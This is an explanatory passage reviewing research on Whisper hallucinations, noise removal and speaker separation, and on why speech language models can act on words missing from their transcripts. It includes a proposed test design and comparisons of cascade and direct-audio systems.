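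Another remedy is to keep a list of known hallucinations and delete them from the finished transcript. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a filter that does this and also removes repeated text. Such a filter can delete real speech if someone actually says "thank you for watching". Zolkepli found that 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on recordings without detected speech exactly matched a phrase on his list, but so did about a fifth of outputs on clips with speech. He concludes that the list works only on audio already known to contain no speech.

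Developers can instead train the recogniser to write nothing over non-speech audio. A Malaysian version of Whisper turbo, trained partly on such audio, wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But it had learned to write less in general, including when someone was speaking. It correctly transcribed 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68.0% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with deliberately repeated speech.

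Zolkepli tried to avoid this by adding training recordings in which a synthetic voice says the typical hallucinated phrases. The model then has to learn from the sound when "thank you for watching" is right and when it is wrong. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained on these recordings. The model trained on them invented words for fewer real non-speech recordings in 31 pairs and transcribed the spoken phrases better in 32.

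| Measure | Whisper large-v3 | Zolkepli's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Words written over room tone | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words written over selected real recordings without detected speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases transcribed correctly | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| WER on LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average CER across 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

This is a better compromise than training on non-speech audio alone, but the CER rose by more than nine points on this multilingual test, and every model in the study did worse on it than the original. Zolkepli also describes a LibriSpeech WER of 4.0% as the limit for a usable product, and his preferred model slightly exceeds it. The improvement on spoken phrases may partly reflect familiarity with synthetic voices, since speech generators produced both the training and test phrases.

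*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called steering, which shifts the vectors inside Whisper's encoder away from patterns associated with hallucination as the model runs, without retraining it. Steering lowered large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio, meaning the share of clips that produced text, from 86.88% to 27.33%, and slightly increased WER on speech. At that rate, a product might still need another safeguard.

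### How removing noise can remove words

Many noise removers work on the spectrogram. MetricGAN+, the one that Chondhekar and colleagues tested, multiplies the amplitude in each small patch of the spectrogram by a number, which is near zero if the patch seems to contain only noise.

If a patch contains both fan noise and a faint "s", multiplying it by 0.1 makes both 20 dB quieter. The "s" is no louder relative to the fan than before, and it may now be too faint for the recogniser to use. The method helps by quietening patches without speech, but a recogniser trained on noisy recordings may already ignore those. The method can also leave abrupt gaps and scraps of noise that natural recordings don't contain. If the recogniser's training data didn't include such distortions, they may cause more errors than the original noise.

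Chondhekar and colleagues tested four recognisers on recordings of 500 mock medical consultations and on nine versions of them with added noise. They tested each version before and after cleaning. Cleaning raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and version, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. Even on the original recordings, it raised the rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

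Noise removal can cause more errors than the noise itself. Whisper's error rate was 6.5% with background noise at 50 dB SNR and 8.8% at 10 dB, but running a noise remover on the 10 dB recordings raised it to 25.8%. The study tested only one noise remover and no SNR below 10 dB, so noise removal might still help in louder noise or with a different program.

de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, cover some of that gap. They used five noise removers on English speech at −2.5 to 10 dB and had both recognisers and 20 people transcribe the results. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER, for two of the noise removers. NCSN++M estimates the clean speech directly, while SGMSE+ generates new speech based on the noisy recording.

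| Listener or recogniser | Noisy speech | Cleaned with NCSN++M | Cleaned with SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |

Removing noise with NCSN++M helped QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, which struggled with the noisy speech, but made transcription worse for people, Parakeet and Whisper. The choice of fixed recogniser therefore matters in a stage-by-stage test. A tester who used QuartzNet to examine a product built on Parakeet would conclude that noise removal gained 13 points, when in the product it lost about 5.

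Audio that sounds cleaner doesn't always produce a better transcript either. SGMSE+ scored best of the five on an automatic measure of sound quality, but had the lowest word accuracy for people and for every recogniser. A program that generates speech can replace an unclear consonant with a clear but wrong one, and then neither a listener nor a recogniser can recover the original from the cleaned file.

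*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) used SAM-Audio, a general program that extracts a described sound from a mixture, to extract speech before transcription. SAM-Audio brought noisy English recordings closer to the clean originals on average, but raised Whisper base's WER from 10.5% to 21.7%. The WER also rose for the other four Whisper versions. The large-v3 result is weak evidence about SAM-Audio, because that version already had a WER of 119% on the unprocessed recordings, far worse than the much smaller base version, which suggests a fault in the setup.

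One possible repair is to mix some of the original recording back in:

output = w · original + (1 − w) · cleaned

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. Adding back some of the original restores speech that cleaning removed, but it also adds noise. De Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier research in which this improved recognition, and in which distortion caused more of the errors than leftover noise did. The tester can choose w by measuring WER on recordings outside the final test set.

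### When cleaning helps

Cleaning the audio helps when it removes more errors than its distortions add. Tests by Kong and colleagues showed that strong recognisers already make few errors in moderate noise, so cleaning has few to remove.

*Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found that noise removal helped on recordings that had high error rates without it and hurt on those that had low ones. Some of this difference could be due to chance, because recordings chosen because their first transcript was unusually bad tend to get a better one on any second attempt. Training the recogniser on cleaned recordings improved its results on cleaned speech, but training and testing it on the noisy originals worked better.

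*Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports a similar pattern for people whose speech is unclear because of a motor disorder. Cleaning the audio helped Whisper before it was trained on such speech, but generally did not help afterwards. Developers who have suitable recordings may therefore get better results from further training than from adding a noise remover.

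There is much more room for improvement when a second person is speaking, and separation recovered most of the quieter speaker's words in Jung and colleagues' mixtures. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, also tried separating overlapping voices before transcription, in a test of seven models on 131 difficult audio clips. They report that accuracy on overlapping speech "improved significantly" and conclude that the models' problem is hearing the words, not understanding language. But they don't say by how much accuracy improved, so Jung and colleagues' result is much stronger evidence.

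Separation can still cause trouble in a complete system. In *Frontend-Assisted Large Audio-Language Models for SLT2026 SmartGlasses Challenge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) transcribed conversations between two people, one of whom wore glasses with four microphones. Their recogniser, SoulX-Transcriber, outputs the words, speakers and times together. They tested it alone and behind two front ends. One, guided source separation, uses the times when each person speaks to extract that person's voice. The other is a neural network that splits the recording into two voices.

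The original recogniser hallucinated more on audio from the front ends, repeating tokens and producing timestamps that drifted away from the speech. Wang and colleagues suspect this was caused by distortions and by the artificial silence that the front ends insert wherever a speaker isn't talking. They then trained the recogniser on about 33 hours of challenge recordings, using processed audio for the versions with front ends.

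After this training, the character error rate, which also penalised wrong speakers and times, was 7.82% without a front end, 6.97% with guided source separation and 7.33% with the neural network. The advantage was clearest in conversations where speakers overlapped 12% to 23% of the time. The overall gains are less certain, because giving guided source separation human-labelled speaking times instead of estimated ones raised its error rate from 6.97% to 7.39%. That unexplained increase is nearly as large as the neural network's gain.

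A few recordings still caused hallucinations, so Wang and colleagues cut those recordings into pieces of about 30 seconds for these scores. A product that processes whole conversations could do worse. For the competition, they chose the trained recogniser without a front end because it was the most stable on full recordings.

Guided source separation also includes a step that removes reverberation, but Wang and colleagues did not test that step alone. In the 2018 study, two dereverberation methods lowered WER in simulated rooms, but the study came out four years before Whisper. To find out whether dereverberation helps a current recogniser, a tester will have to run the chain with and without that step.

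## Why a model can act on words missing from the transcript

When a voice system converts speech to text and passes on only the text, every later step depends on that text. But many voice products now use a speech language model that works from the audio and never reads the transcript, which a separate recogniser produces for the screen or the log.

According to OpenAI's *Realtime* documentation, its voice models take in audio directly, and a different model produces the transcript. OpenAI warns developers that the transcript may differ from the voice model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide". The two processes run separately, so the transcript can arrive before or after the reply.

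In the forum thread *Gemini Live API*, a developer reports saying "My wifi doesn't work" to Google's voice model. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded correctly to the wifi problem. A text-only model would have had little chance of working out "wifi" from that transcript. Later posts describe similar mismatches in newer versions. The wifi example is one person's account, and the participants only guess that Google uses a separate recogniser.

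A cascade would have passed the mistake on to the language model. Its transcript can be wrong about what the person said, but it is exactly what the language model received. A transcript from a separate recogniser can also be wrong about what the model received.

### What the audio can hold that the transcript cannot

Suppose an assistant asks whether to cancel an order, and the user is equally likely to say "yes" or "no". Let Y be the user's answer, A the audio and T the transcript. The mutual information I(A;Y) measures how much the audio reduces the uncertainty about Y. A choice between two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a clear recording removes all of it, so I(A;Y) is 1 bit.

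If the recogniser always leaves out the reply, I(T;Y) is 0. If it swaps "yes" and "no" one time in ten, then

I(T;Y) = 1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

The transcript is right 90% of the time but has lost almost half of the information, because a reader can't tell which transcripts are wrong. In general,

I(A;Y) ≥ I(T;Y)

This is the data processing inequality. Anyone who has the audio could run the same recogniser and get the same transcript, so the transcript can't contain any information about Y that the audio lacks. Billa calls the difference between the two sides the acoustic surplus.

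The inequality applies only if the recogniser works from the audio alone. OpenAI also lets developers give the recogniser keywords, such as a list of customers' names. If the list helps it resolve an unclear name, the transcript contains information from the list as well as from the audio.

The inequality also compares the transcript with the full recording, but the model uses only what its encoder extracts from that recording. If M stands for the vectors that the encoder produces, the same argument gives I(A;Y) ≥ I(M;Y). *EvA* (2026) applies this to audio language models and points out that further training of the parts after the encoder can't restore evidence that the encoder has lost. Neither inequality shows whether M or T holds more information about the task. A model with a poor encoder could lose a "no" that a good recogniser writes down.

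Information can also reach a model in a form it can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Computation, such as transcribing speech, can make information usable, so a limited model may do better with a transcript than with the audio. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), for example, a model answered trivia questions at least as well from text as from speech with the same words.

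Evidence that models use what the transcript leaves out is mixed. Billa could still read pitch and loudness from Ultravox's internal vectors, but removing the directions that encoded them lowered its emotion recognition accuracy only from 40.8% to 37.7%. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), however, reports that vocal cues changed the decisions of eleven systems that take in audio, but not those of a words-only cascade. The inequality shows that a model could act on something missing from the transcript, but finding out whether it does requires testing that model.

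### Two systems with different errors

The recogniser and the speech language model are separate networks, so they can fail on different words. Recognisers also differ from one another in the errors they make. *MOVER* (2025) describes ROVER, a method that uses these differences by lining up several recognisers' transcripts word by word and taking a vote.

The recogniser and the model can have equal error rates and still get different words wrong. In an invented example, each gets 50 of the same 1,000 words wrong, but only 30 of those words are wrong in both. The model then correctly interprets 20 words that are wrong in the transcript and misinterprets 20 that the transcript has right.

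How much the recogniser's errors overlap with the model's depends on the cause. Mansoor and colleagues found that their eleven recognisers all made some of the same errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic but differed widely on whispered speech. If the recogniser and the model share a faulty microphone or noise remover, they may lose the same words.

OpenAI's developer guide *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) includes logs of conversations with an insurance assistant. In one, the separate recogniser's output was "No, can you ask me by name again?" The voice model's transcript of the same audio had "my name" instead of "by name" and ended with "this is important". The guide also describes a call in which the recogniser transcribed "I had otoo accident" and the model replied about an auto accident. That case is weaker evidence, since a text-only model could have inferred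 "auto" from "otoo" in a call about an insurance claim.

The voice model can also use the earlier conversation to interpret an unclear word, which a separate recogniser that receives only the latest audio can't do.

### A task that needs only part of the sentence

A recogniser has to choose every word, but an assistant may only have to choose between a few actions. If noise covers part of "turn the heat down", the remaining sound may fit "heat", "feet" and "seat" about equally well, and the recogniser may write the wrong one. An assistant that controls only the heating, the lights and a timer can still pick the right action, because only "heat" matches something it can do.

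Billa measured how little text some tasks need. He read out the words that Ultravox's internal vectors most resembled near the end of its processing, and only 34% of these words appeared in the reference text. He then gave the words to a separate copy of Llama, the language model inside Ultravox, and compared its answers with Ultravox's. In the scores below, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

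| Task | Agreement with Ultravox |
|---|---|
| Sorting news into four topics | 0.94 |
| Answering common-sense questions | 0.25 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.14 |

A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic, but whether a text is positive can depend on a single "not", which is easily lost. Similarly, a few recognisable words in a spoken command may be enough to tell a request about the heating from one about the lights, but a model that works from fragments may confuse "don't order the fish" with "order the fish".

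### One line of text and two voices

Suppose Ana says "set the timer for ten minutes" and Ben talks over the end of her sentence with "make it twelve". A recogniser that writes one line of text may transcribe only Ana, even though the recording also contains Ben's voice.

The speech language model receives the same mixture and can act without first transcribing it into a single line of text. It might set the timer for twelve minutes, although the transcript contains only "ten". But it could also follow the louder voice, as the recogniser did, or confuse the two requests.

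This mismatch can happen even when the recogniser makes no mistake. If a developer wants the screen to show only the main speaker's words, leaving Ben out is correct. The model's input still includes his voice unless an earlier stage removes it.

### A correct transcript and a wrong reply

A model can also fail to act on words that are in the transcript. In another of OpenAI's logged conversations, the assistant read a policy number back as "EG007-PX75". The caller's objection appears as "No, I said X007-PX75" in both the separate recogniser's transcript and the voice model's own, but the assistant thanked the caller for the clarification and repeated "EG007-PX75".

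The log doesn't show why. The model may have misheard the number again while producing its reply, or it may have kept the wrong number from earlier in the conversation. In either case, someone who read only the caller's words would have no reason to expect the wrong number in the claim.

Research on the internal workings of speech language models suggests how they can mishear independently of a recogniser. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text. For each spoken word, they applied the model's output layer to its intermediate vectors to find which words those vectors most resembled. In one model, the spoken word was among the top ten candidates in at least one layer for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural speech, although nobody had trained the model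 to transcribe.

This internal text sometimes contained similar-sounding words instead of the spoken ones. Such a model can therefore make its own recognition errors, which may differ from those in the displayed transcript. However, these were small research models, and the method may fail to find words that the models recognized correctly.

### Logs and safety checks that read only text

Companies use transcripts to investigate complaints, look for faults and check conversations for harmful content. If a separate recogniser produces the transcript, they are reviewing a different input from the one the model acted on.

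A reviewer who reads "My wife isn't well" followed by advice about a router would think the assistant had ignored someone's distress, and one who reads the transcript of Ana and Ben's timer request would think the model had invented the twelve minutes. A safety check on the transcript can't flag a harmful request that is missing from it, and may block a harmless one that the recogniser got wrong. The transcript can also arrive after the reply, so the check may finish too late unless the product delays the reply.

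Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the form of the input affects automatic safety checks. They created 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 harmless synthetic conversations by having GPT-4o rewrite one turn in each version to add harmful content, such as threats or deception, at one of five levels of severity. A speech generator then voiced the new turns. In a check of 160 conversations, human raters recognised 97% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 15% of the harmless ones.

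Language models rated each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), using text, audio or both. The study measured sensitivity as the average drop in rating from the harmless originals to the unsafe versions, at the severity level where that drop was smallest. A negative value means that for at least one severity level, the model rated the unsafe versions as safer on average than the originals.

Llama, which received only text, had a sensitivity that fell from 0.457 with the exact script to 0.282 with transcripts from a large version of Whisper, although Whisper got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that most of the evidence of harm is in a few words, so a few errors can remove it.

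That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The smaller Whisper base got 5.27% of the words wrong, yet Llama's sensitivity was slightly higher with its transcripts, at 0.288. Another judge, MiniCPM-o, improved from −0.127 with the exact script to 0.226 with the large Whisper's transcripts. Losing words shouldn't make a judge better, so differences in punctuation or how the text is divided into turns may also affect the ratings.

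The table shows the sensitivity of six judges that can take in audio. The text is the exact script, without recognition errors.

| Judge | Text | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON 2 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

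Adding audio to the text clearly hurt Qwen2-Audio. For the other five judges, the 95% intervals for text alone and for both inputs overlap. The paper's evaluation on the full collection gives quite different values, such as 0.229 for Qwen2-Audio with text and 0.231 with both. MERaLiON did best with audio in that evaluation but best with text in the table. These results are too inconsistent to establish which input works best for each judge.

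Audio helped Gemini order the severity levels when the text contained errors. With the exact script, it ordered all pairs of levels correctly. With transcripts from the large Whisper model, it ordered 40% of the pairs correctly from text alone and 80% when it also had the audio. But its sensitivity fell to 0.015 with or without the audio, so it hardly distinguished the least detectable level from harmless conversation.

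All of this speech was synthetic and easy to recognise. Noise, reverberation or overlapping speakers would cause more transcription errors, and perhaps more errors by the judges that receive the audio. These judges are also separate models from the one that acted, so they may interpret the same recording differently.

Keeping the audio at least lets someone check later for words missing from the transcript. OpenAI lets developers retrieve a user's audio after noise cancellation and speech detection. This version is closer than the original microphone signal to what the model received. A useful log would store it with the transcript, the reply and any action the model took.

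### Having the model transcribe its own input

In its 2025 guide, OpenAI suggests sending the voice model a second request, outside the conversation, to transcribe what the user just said. Using the same model to reply and transcribe should reduce mismatches between the reply and the transcript. The model can also draw on the earlier conversation, and in one log it correctly wrote a caller's name that the separate recogniser got wrong.

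The resulting transcript is a second interpretation of the audio and can differ from the one behind the reply. In the policy-number conversation, the model's transcript had "X007" and its reply had "EG007" both times. The transcription requests covered only the latest turn, while the reply also drew on the earlier conversation. In another log, the model's transcript had only half the letters of a caller's first name, but its reply used the whole name.

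Sending a request too early can also cause errors. In one of the logs, the separate recogniser wrote "Hello", while the voice model's transcript read "Hello. How can I help you today?" The usage record for that request lists no audio. The example program can send its request as soon as the service reports that speech has stopped, so the model may have written a likely greeting before the service added the audio to the conversation. OpenAI advises developers to wait until the audio has been added.

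A model may also answer the speech instead of transcribing it. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) reports a WER of 7.4% for one model on people reading text aloud, but 86.0% on a set of synthetic spoken questions. The paper attributes most of the high error rates in its tests to models trying to answer the questions. OpenAI's suggested instructions include a lengthy prohibition on answering.

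Even a model that follows its instructions can leave sounds that affected its answer out of its written description. In one example from *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, a model identified a roar as a lion's when it received the audio, but answered "wolf" when it worked from its own description of the clip.

The method is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser if each request includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it includes the whole conversation. The lower estimate may be too low, because the usage records behind it list no audio even though the transcripts clearly follow the speech.

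A developer who can afford both transcripts can also use the one from the separate recogniser. If the voice model misheard a word, its own transcript may repeat the error, while the separate recogniser may have the word right. A reviewer can use disagreements between the transcripts to choose which recordings to listen to. The reviewer also has to compare the transcripts with the reply, because in the policy-number conversation both transcripts agreed on the caller's correction and the assistant still used the wrong number.

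Some developers in the *Gemini Live API* thread have the voice model write out the user's request and pass it to another program. The log then contains the exact words that program acted on, but they are still the model's version of the request. One developer, who tells the model to correct the text from context, says the wording may change.

In another design, the model first writes a transcript and then uses it to produce the final output. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) examines translation models of this kind. They still have access to the audio when they translate, so the transcript need not determine the result. To check whether the translation follows the transcript or the audio, the researchers replace part of the transcript with unrelated text and leave the audio unchanged.

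## Testing what the model acted on

A tester can replace part of the transcript only if the model produces one before it acts. If the model acts directly on the audio, the tester can instead send the same recording to the model and to a recogniser and compare how each handled the word the action depends on.

### The two-by-two test

Suppose an assistant controls the heating, the lights and the music, and users say things like "turn the heat down". The word "heat" decides the action. The test has five steps:

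1. Record commands in which one word decides the action, and use each possible word equally often.
2. Add the noise, reverberation or second voice, and save the mixture as a file.
3. Send that file to the recogniser and, in a new conversation each time, to the model.
4. Mark whether the decisive word is in the transcript, without looking at the action.
5. Mark whether the action was right, without looking at the transcript.

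The action is the instruction that reached the heating, which can differ from what the assistant said. The table shows a possible result for 200 recordings. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Right action | Wrong action or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive word in the transcript | 128 | 12 | 140 |
| Decisive word missing | 33 | 27 | 60 |

In 33 recordings, the assistant did what the user asked even though the transcript omits the word that requested the action. In another 12, the transcript includes the word but the assistant still acted incorrectly, as with the policy number that an assistant kept repeating wrongly. Someone investigating complaints from the transcripts alone could misjudge all 45.

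The noise level determines how much the test can reveal. The recogniser misses few words in clean speech, so the second row is almost empty, while in extreme noise nearly every right action is a guess. A short trial at several levels helps find one where the recogniser misses perhaps a third of the decisive words.

When speakers overlap, the word that determines what the assistant does can come from the second speaker, like the "twelve" in Ben's correction to the timer. The tester therefore has to decide before the test whose instruction the assistant should follow.

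### Measuring guesses

With three possible actions, an assistant that missed the decisive word would still be right by chance about a third of the time. To measure how often this happens, the tester repeats the 60 recordings from the second row with the decisive word silenced. As with reverberation, it is best to silence the word in the dry speech, with a small margin on each side, before adding the same room reverberation and noise.

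Suppose the assistant is now right in 18 of the 60 recordings, compared with 33 when the word was present. Each recording has two results:

| | Right with the word silenced | Wrong with the word silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the word present | 13 | 20 |
| Wrong with the word present | 5 | 22 |

McNemar's test uses only the 25 recordings in which the result changed. If the word made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. The sound of the word therefore almost certainly influenced the action.

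A simple model estimates how often. If the assistant recognises the word in a share h of the recordings and otherwise guesses with a success rate g, then

share right = h + (1 − h) · g

Here the share right is 33 ÷ 60, or 0.55, and g is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.30. This gives h = (0.55 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.36, or about 21 of the 60 recordings.

The estimate is rough. Noise that partly covers "heat" can make it sound like "beat" and lead the assistant to choose the music. Silence can't do this, so the assistant may guess worse in noise than the control suggests. It may also ask the user to repeat the command more often when the command has an obvious gap, which would make g too low. Counting these requests separately from wrong actions shows whether this happened.

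### What a text-only model could have done

A wrong word in the transcript can still reveal the answer, as "otoo accident" did in the insurance call. The silenced control doesn't measure this, so the tester also gives the 60 transcripts to a text-only language model with the same instructions. If the text-only model is right in 24 cases, the speech language model's advantage is 9 recordings over the transcript, compared with 15 over the silenced control.

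Running the text-only model on all 200 transcripts allows an overall comparison of the two designs. Suppose it is right for 137 of the 140 transcripts that contain the decisive word. With the 24 it gets right among the other 60, the cascade's total is 161. The speech language model is right for 128 and 33 of the same two groups of recordings, which also makes 161. It does act on words that the transcript lacks, but it is no more accurate overall. Testing only the recordings on which the recogniser failed would not have shown this.

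*AUDITA* (2026), a set of questions about audio, compares answers based on the recording with answers based on Whisper's transcript of it. GPT-4o answered 14.87% of the questions correctly from the audio and 7.26% from the transcript. The paper attributes the gain to sounds that a transcript can't capture, such as melody and instrumentation. With speech in noise, the same gap could also arise because the recogniser got words wrong. A third test using a correct transcript would separate the two explanations. If the model scored as well with the correct transcript as with the audio, recognition errors would be enough to explain the gap.

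### Korean questions and spoken commands

Studies comparing speech language models with cascades in noise have produced conflicting results. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) used 1,500 Korean questions about written passages, read by a single synthetic voice, and added non-speech noise at levels from 20 to −10 dB. The cascade combined Whisper large-v3 with the text model Qwen2.5-7B. The speech language model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which builds on the same text model.

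The score is F1, here a measure of how closely the answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Noise level | Cascade | Direct audio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.037 |
| 10 dB | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.044 |
| 0 dB | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.053 |
| −5 dB | 0.666 | 0.735 | 0.069 |
| −10 dB | 0.518 | 0.630 | 0.112 |

Qwen2.5-Omni, which took the audio directly, outscored the cascade at every noise level, but a third of its 0.112 lead at −10 dB was already there without noise. That part can't come from recognition errors, because the cascade's text model scored only 0.819 even with the exact written questions, less than Qwen2.5-Omni scored on clean audio. The two language models are only roughly matched, perhaps because training for audio changed the one inside Qwen2.5-Omni. The rest of the lead reflects noise, since the cascade's score fell by 0.295 between clean audio and −10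 dB, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell by 0.220.

Small recognition errors could change a question's meaning. For example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts that differed from the correct question by exactly one character, and the average F1 on these was 0.647. They also told the text models that the question might contain recognition errors. This made almost no difference to the scores of the two largest models and lowered the score of another, SOLAR, by 0.037.

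Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, tested how well both designs convert spoken commands into structured instructions, such as "decrease" and "heat". They trained both on the same written examples, then tested them in babble made from three to seven voices. They also tested both language models on the exact text of the commands, which the Korean comparison did not do.

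The table shows the results for the 7B models, with the score for direct audio first and the cascade's second.

| Test | Exact text | Clean | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands, all fields right | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 98.3 | 87.8 / 82.9 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| Home-assistant requests, type of request right | 91.6 / 91.2 | 86.0 / 82.0 | 59.5 / 50.7 | 33.3 / 26.1 |
| Home-assistant requests, F1 for details | 83.2 / 83.9 | 65.1 / 59.8 | 42.3 / 39.6 | 22.4 / 20.7 |
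| Commands for the company's own product, all right | 94.4 / 93.9 | 90.2 / 89.7 | 76.8 / 73.6 | 55.3 / 44.8 |

The language models did about equally well when given exact text, so differences in reasoning explain little of the performance gap in noise. The advantage of direct audio was less consistent with the smaller 3B models. On details such as dates and music genres, they scored 38.8 with direct audio and 39.0 with the cascade at 5 dB. The 3B cascade also did slightly better on the company's own commands until the noise reached 5 dB.

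Two examples at 5 dB fall into opposite corners of the two-by-two table. In one, someone said "heat down", and Whisper wrote "Feet down." The cascade's language model then tried to deactivate an object called "feet", while the speech language model correctly decreased the heat. In the other, the transcript of a request for rap music was correct, but the speech language model chose rock. Choi and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the errors and don't report how often each kind occurred. They trained each system only once and used only language models from the Qwen family.

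### Where the cascade did better

Billa reached the opposite conclusion about noise. He tested four speech language models and several cascades on classifying news topics, labelling texts as positive or negative, and answering common-sense questions. With babble at 0 dB, a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the sentiment and common-sense tasks.

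Accuracy on clean speech can be misleading. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points more accurate than the cascade at judging sentiment in clean speech, but 5.6 points less accurate at 0 dB.

Billa's main method was to match the language models. If a speech language model built on an old text model loses to a cascade with a newer one, the difference may have nothing to do with audio. Billa therefore paired Whisper with the same text model that each open speech language model contains, for example Llama 3.1 for Ultravox, and compared their answers item by item. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

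κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems that choose among four equally common news topics would agree 25% of the time by chance. Ultravox and its matched cascade reached a kappa of 0.93 on news, which would then mean they gave the same answer on about 95% of items. On common-sense questions, Ultravox's kappa was 0.65 with the Qwen2.5 cascade and 0.78 with the matched one, so part of the apparent difference between the designs came from the language models.

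When Ultravox and its matched cascade were both wrong about a news topic, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so the errors are better evidence of how Llama reasons than of how Ultravox processes sound. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched cascade (kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on the three tasks).

However, the published noise figures are for the Qwen2.5 cascade, not the matched cascades. This may not matter much, because how much a cascade loses in noise seems to depend mainly on the recogniser. Jung and Choi tested four text models on the same noisy transcripts, and at −10 dB each kept between 63% and 71% of its score with exact text.

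### Text inside the speech language model

Billa also looked for a reason why Ultravox behaves so much like a cascade. He read words out of its internal vectors and compared them with the reference text. Almost none matched in the first half of the network, and the share that matched was highest, at 34%, in the last layer he examined. For a recording that mentions the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the internal text included "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share of matching words peaked at 23%. Internal transcription also varies by model in the examples from Sternberg and colleagues' study, and one model with random initial values showed none.

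To test whether the models depend on this text, Billa removed the directions in the vectors that predict words. Ultravox's accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on all five tasks. Removing the same number of random directions lowered its accuracy only from 82.9% to 78.9% on news, but from 70.4% to 58.6% on common-sense questions.

The experiment shows that Ultravox needs these directions to answer, which is weaker than Billa's conclusion that an internal transcript is causally necessary. Judging sentiment is a choice between two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 0% means that Ultravox had stopped giving usable answers. Billa removed the directions while the model was writing its reply as well as while it processed the speech, so the removal may have destroyed its ability to write.

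Text inside the model also doesn't rule out actions based on words missing from the displayed transcript, because the two texts can differ.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

| | Korean questions | Spoken commands | *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech language models | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Recogniser | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 |
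| Task | Answering from a written passage | Turning commands into instructions | Topics, sentiment, common sense |
| Speech in the noise test | One synthetic voice | Recorded commands | Two synthetic voices |
| Noise | Non-speech sounds | Babble | Babble |
| More accurate in noise | Direct audio | Mostly direct audio | Cascade |

All three studies used the same recogniser, so it can't explain the conflict in their results. The type of noise alone can't explain it either, because direct audio mostly did better in babble too.

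The most obvious remaining difference is the speech language model. Both studies in which direct audio did better used Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa did not test and which may handle noise better than the four models he did. The two studies share their lead researchers and most of their methods, so they are not fully independent.

The tasks also differ greatly. At 0 dB, the 7B cascade lost 45 points on the company's product commands, while Billa's lost at most 4.2 points on any of his text-based tasks. A few words are enough to identify a news topic, but a short command may contain only one word that matters. When a cascade loses as little as Billa's did, a speech language model can gain very little by avoiding transcription errors.

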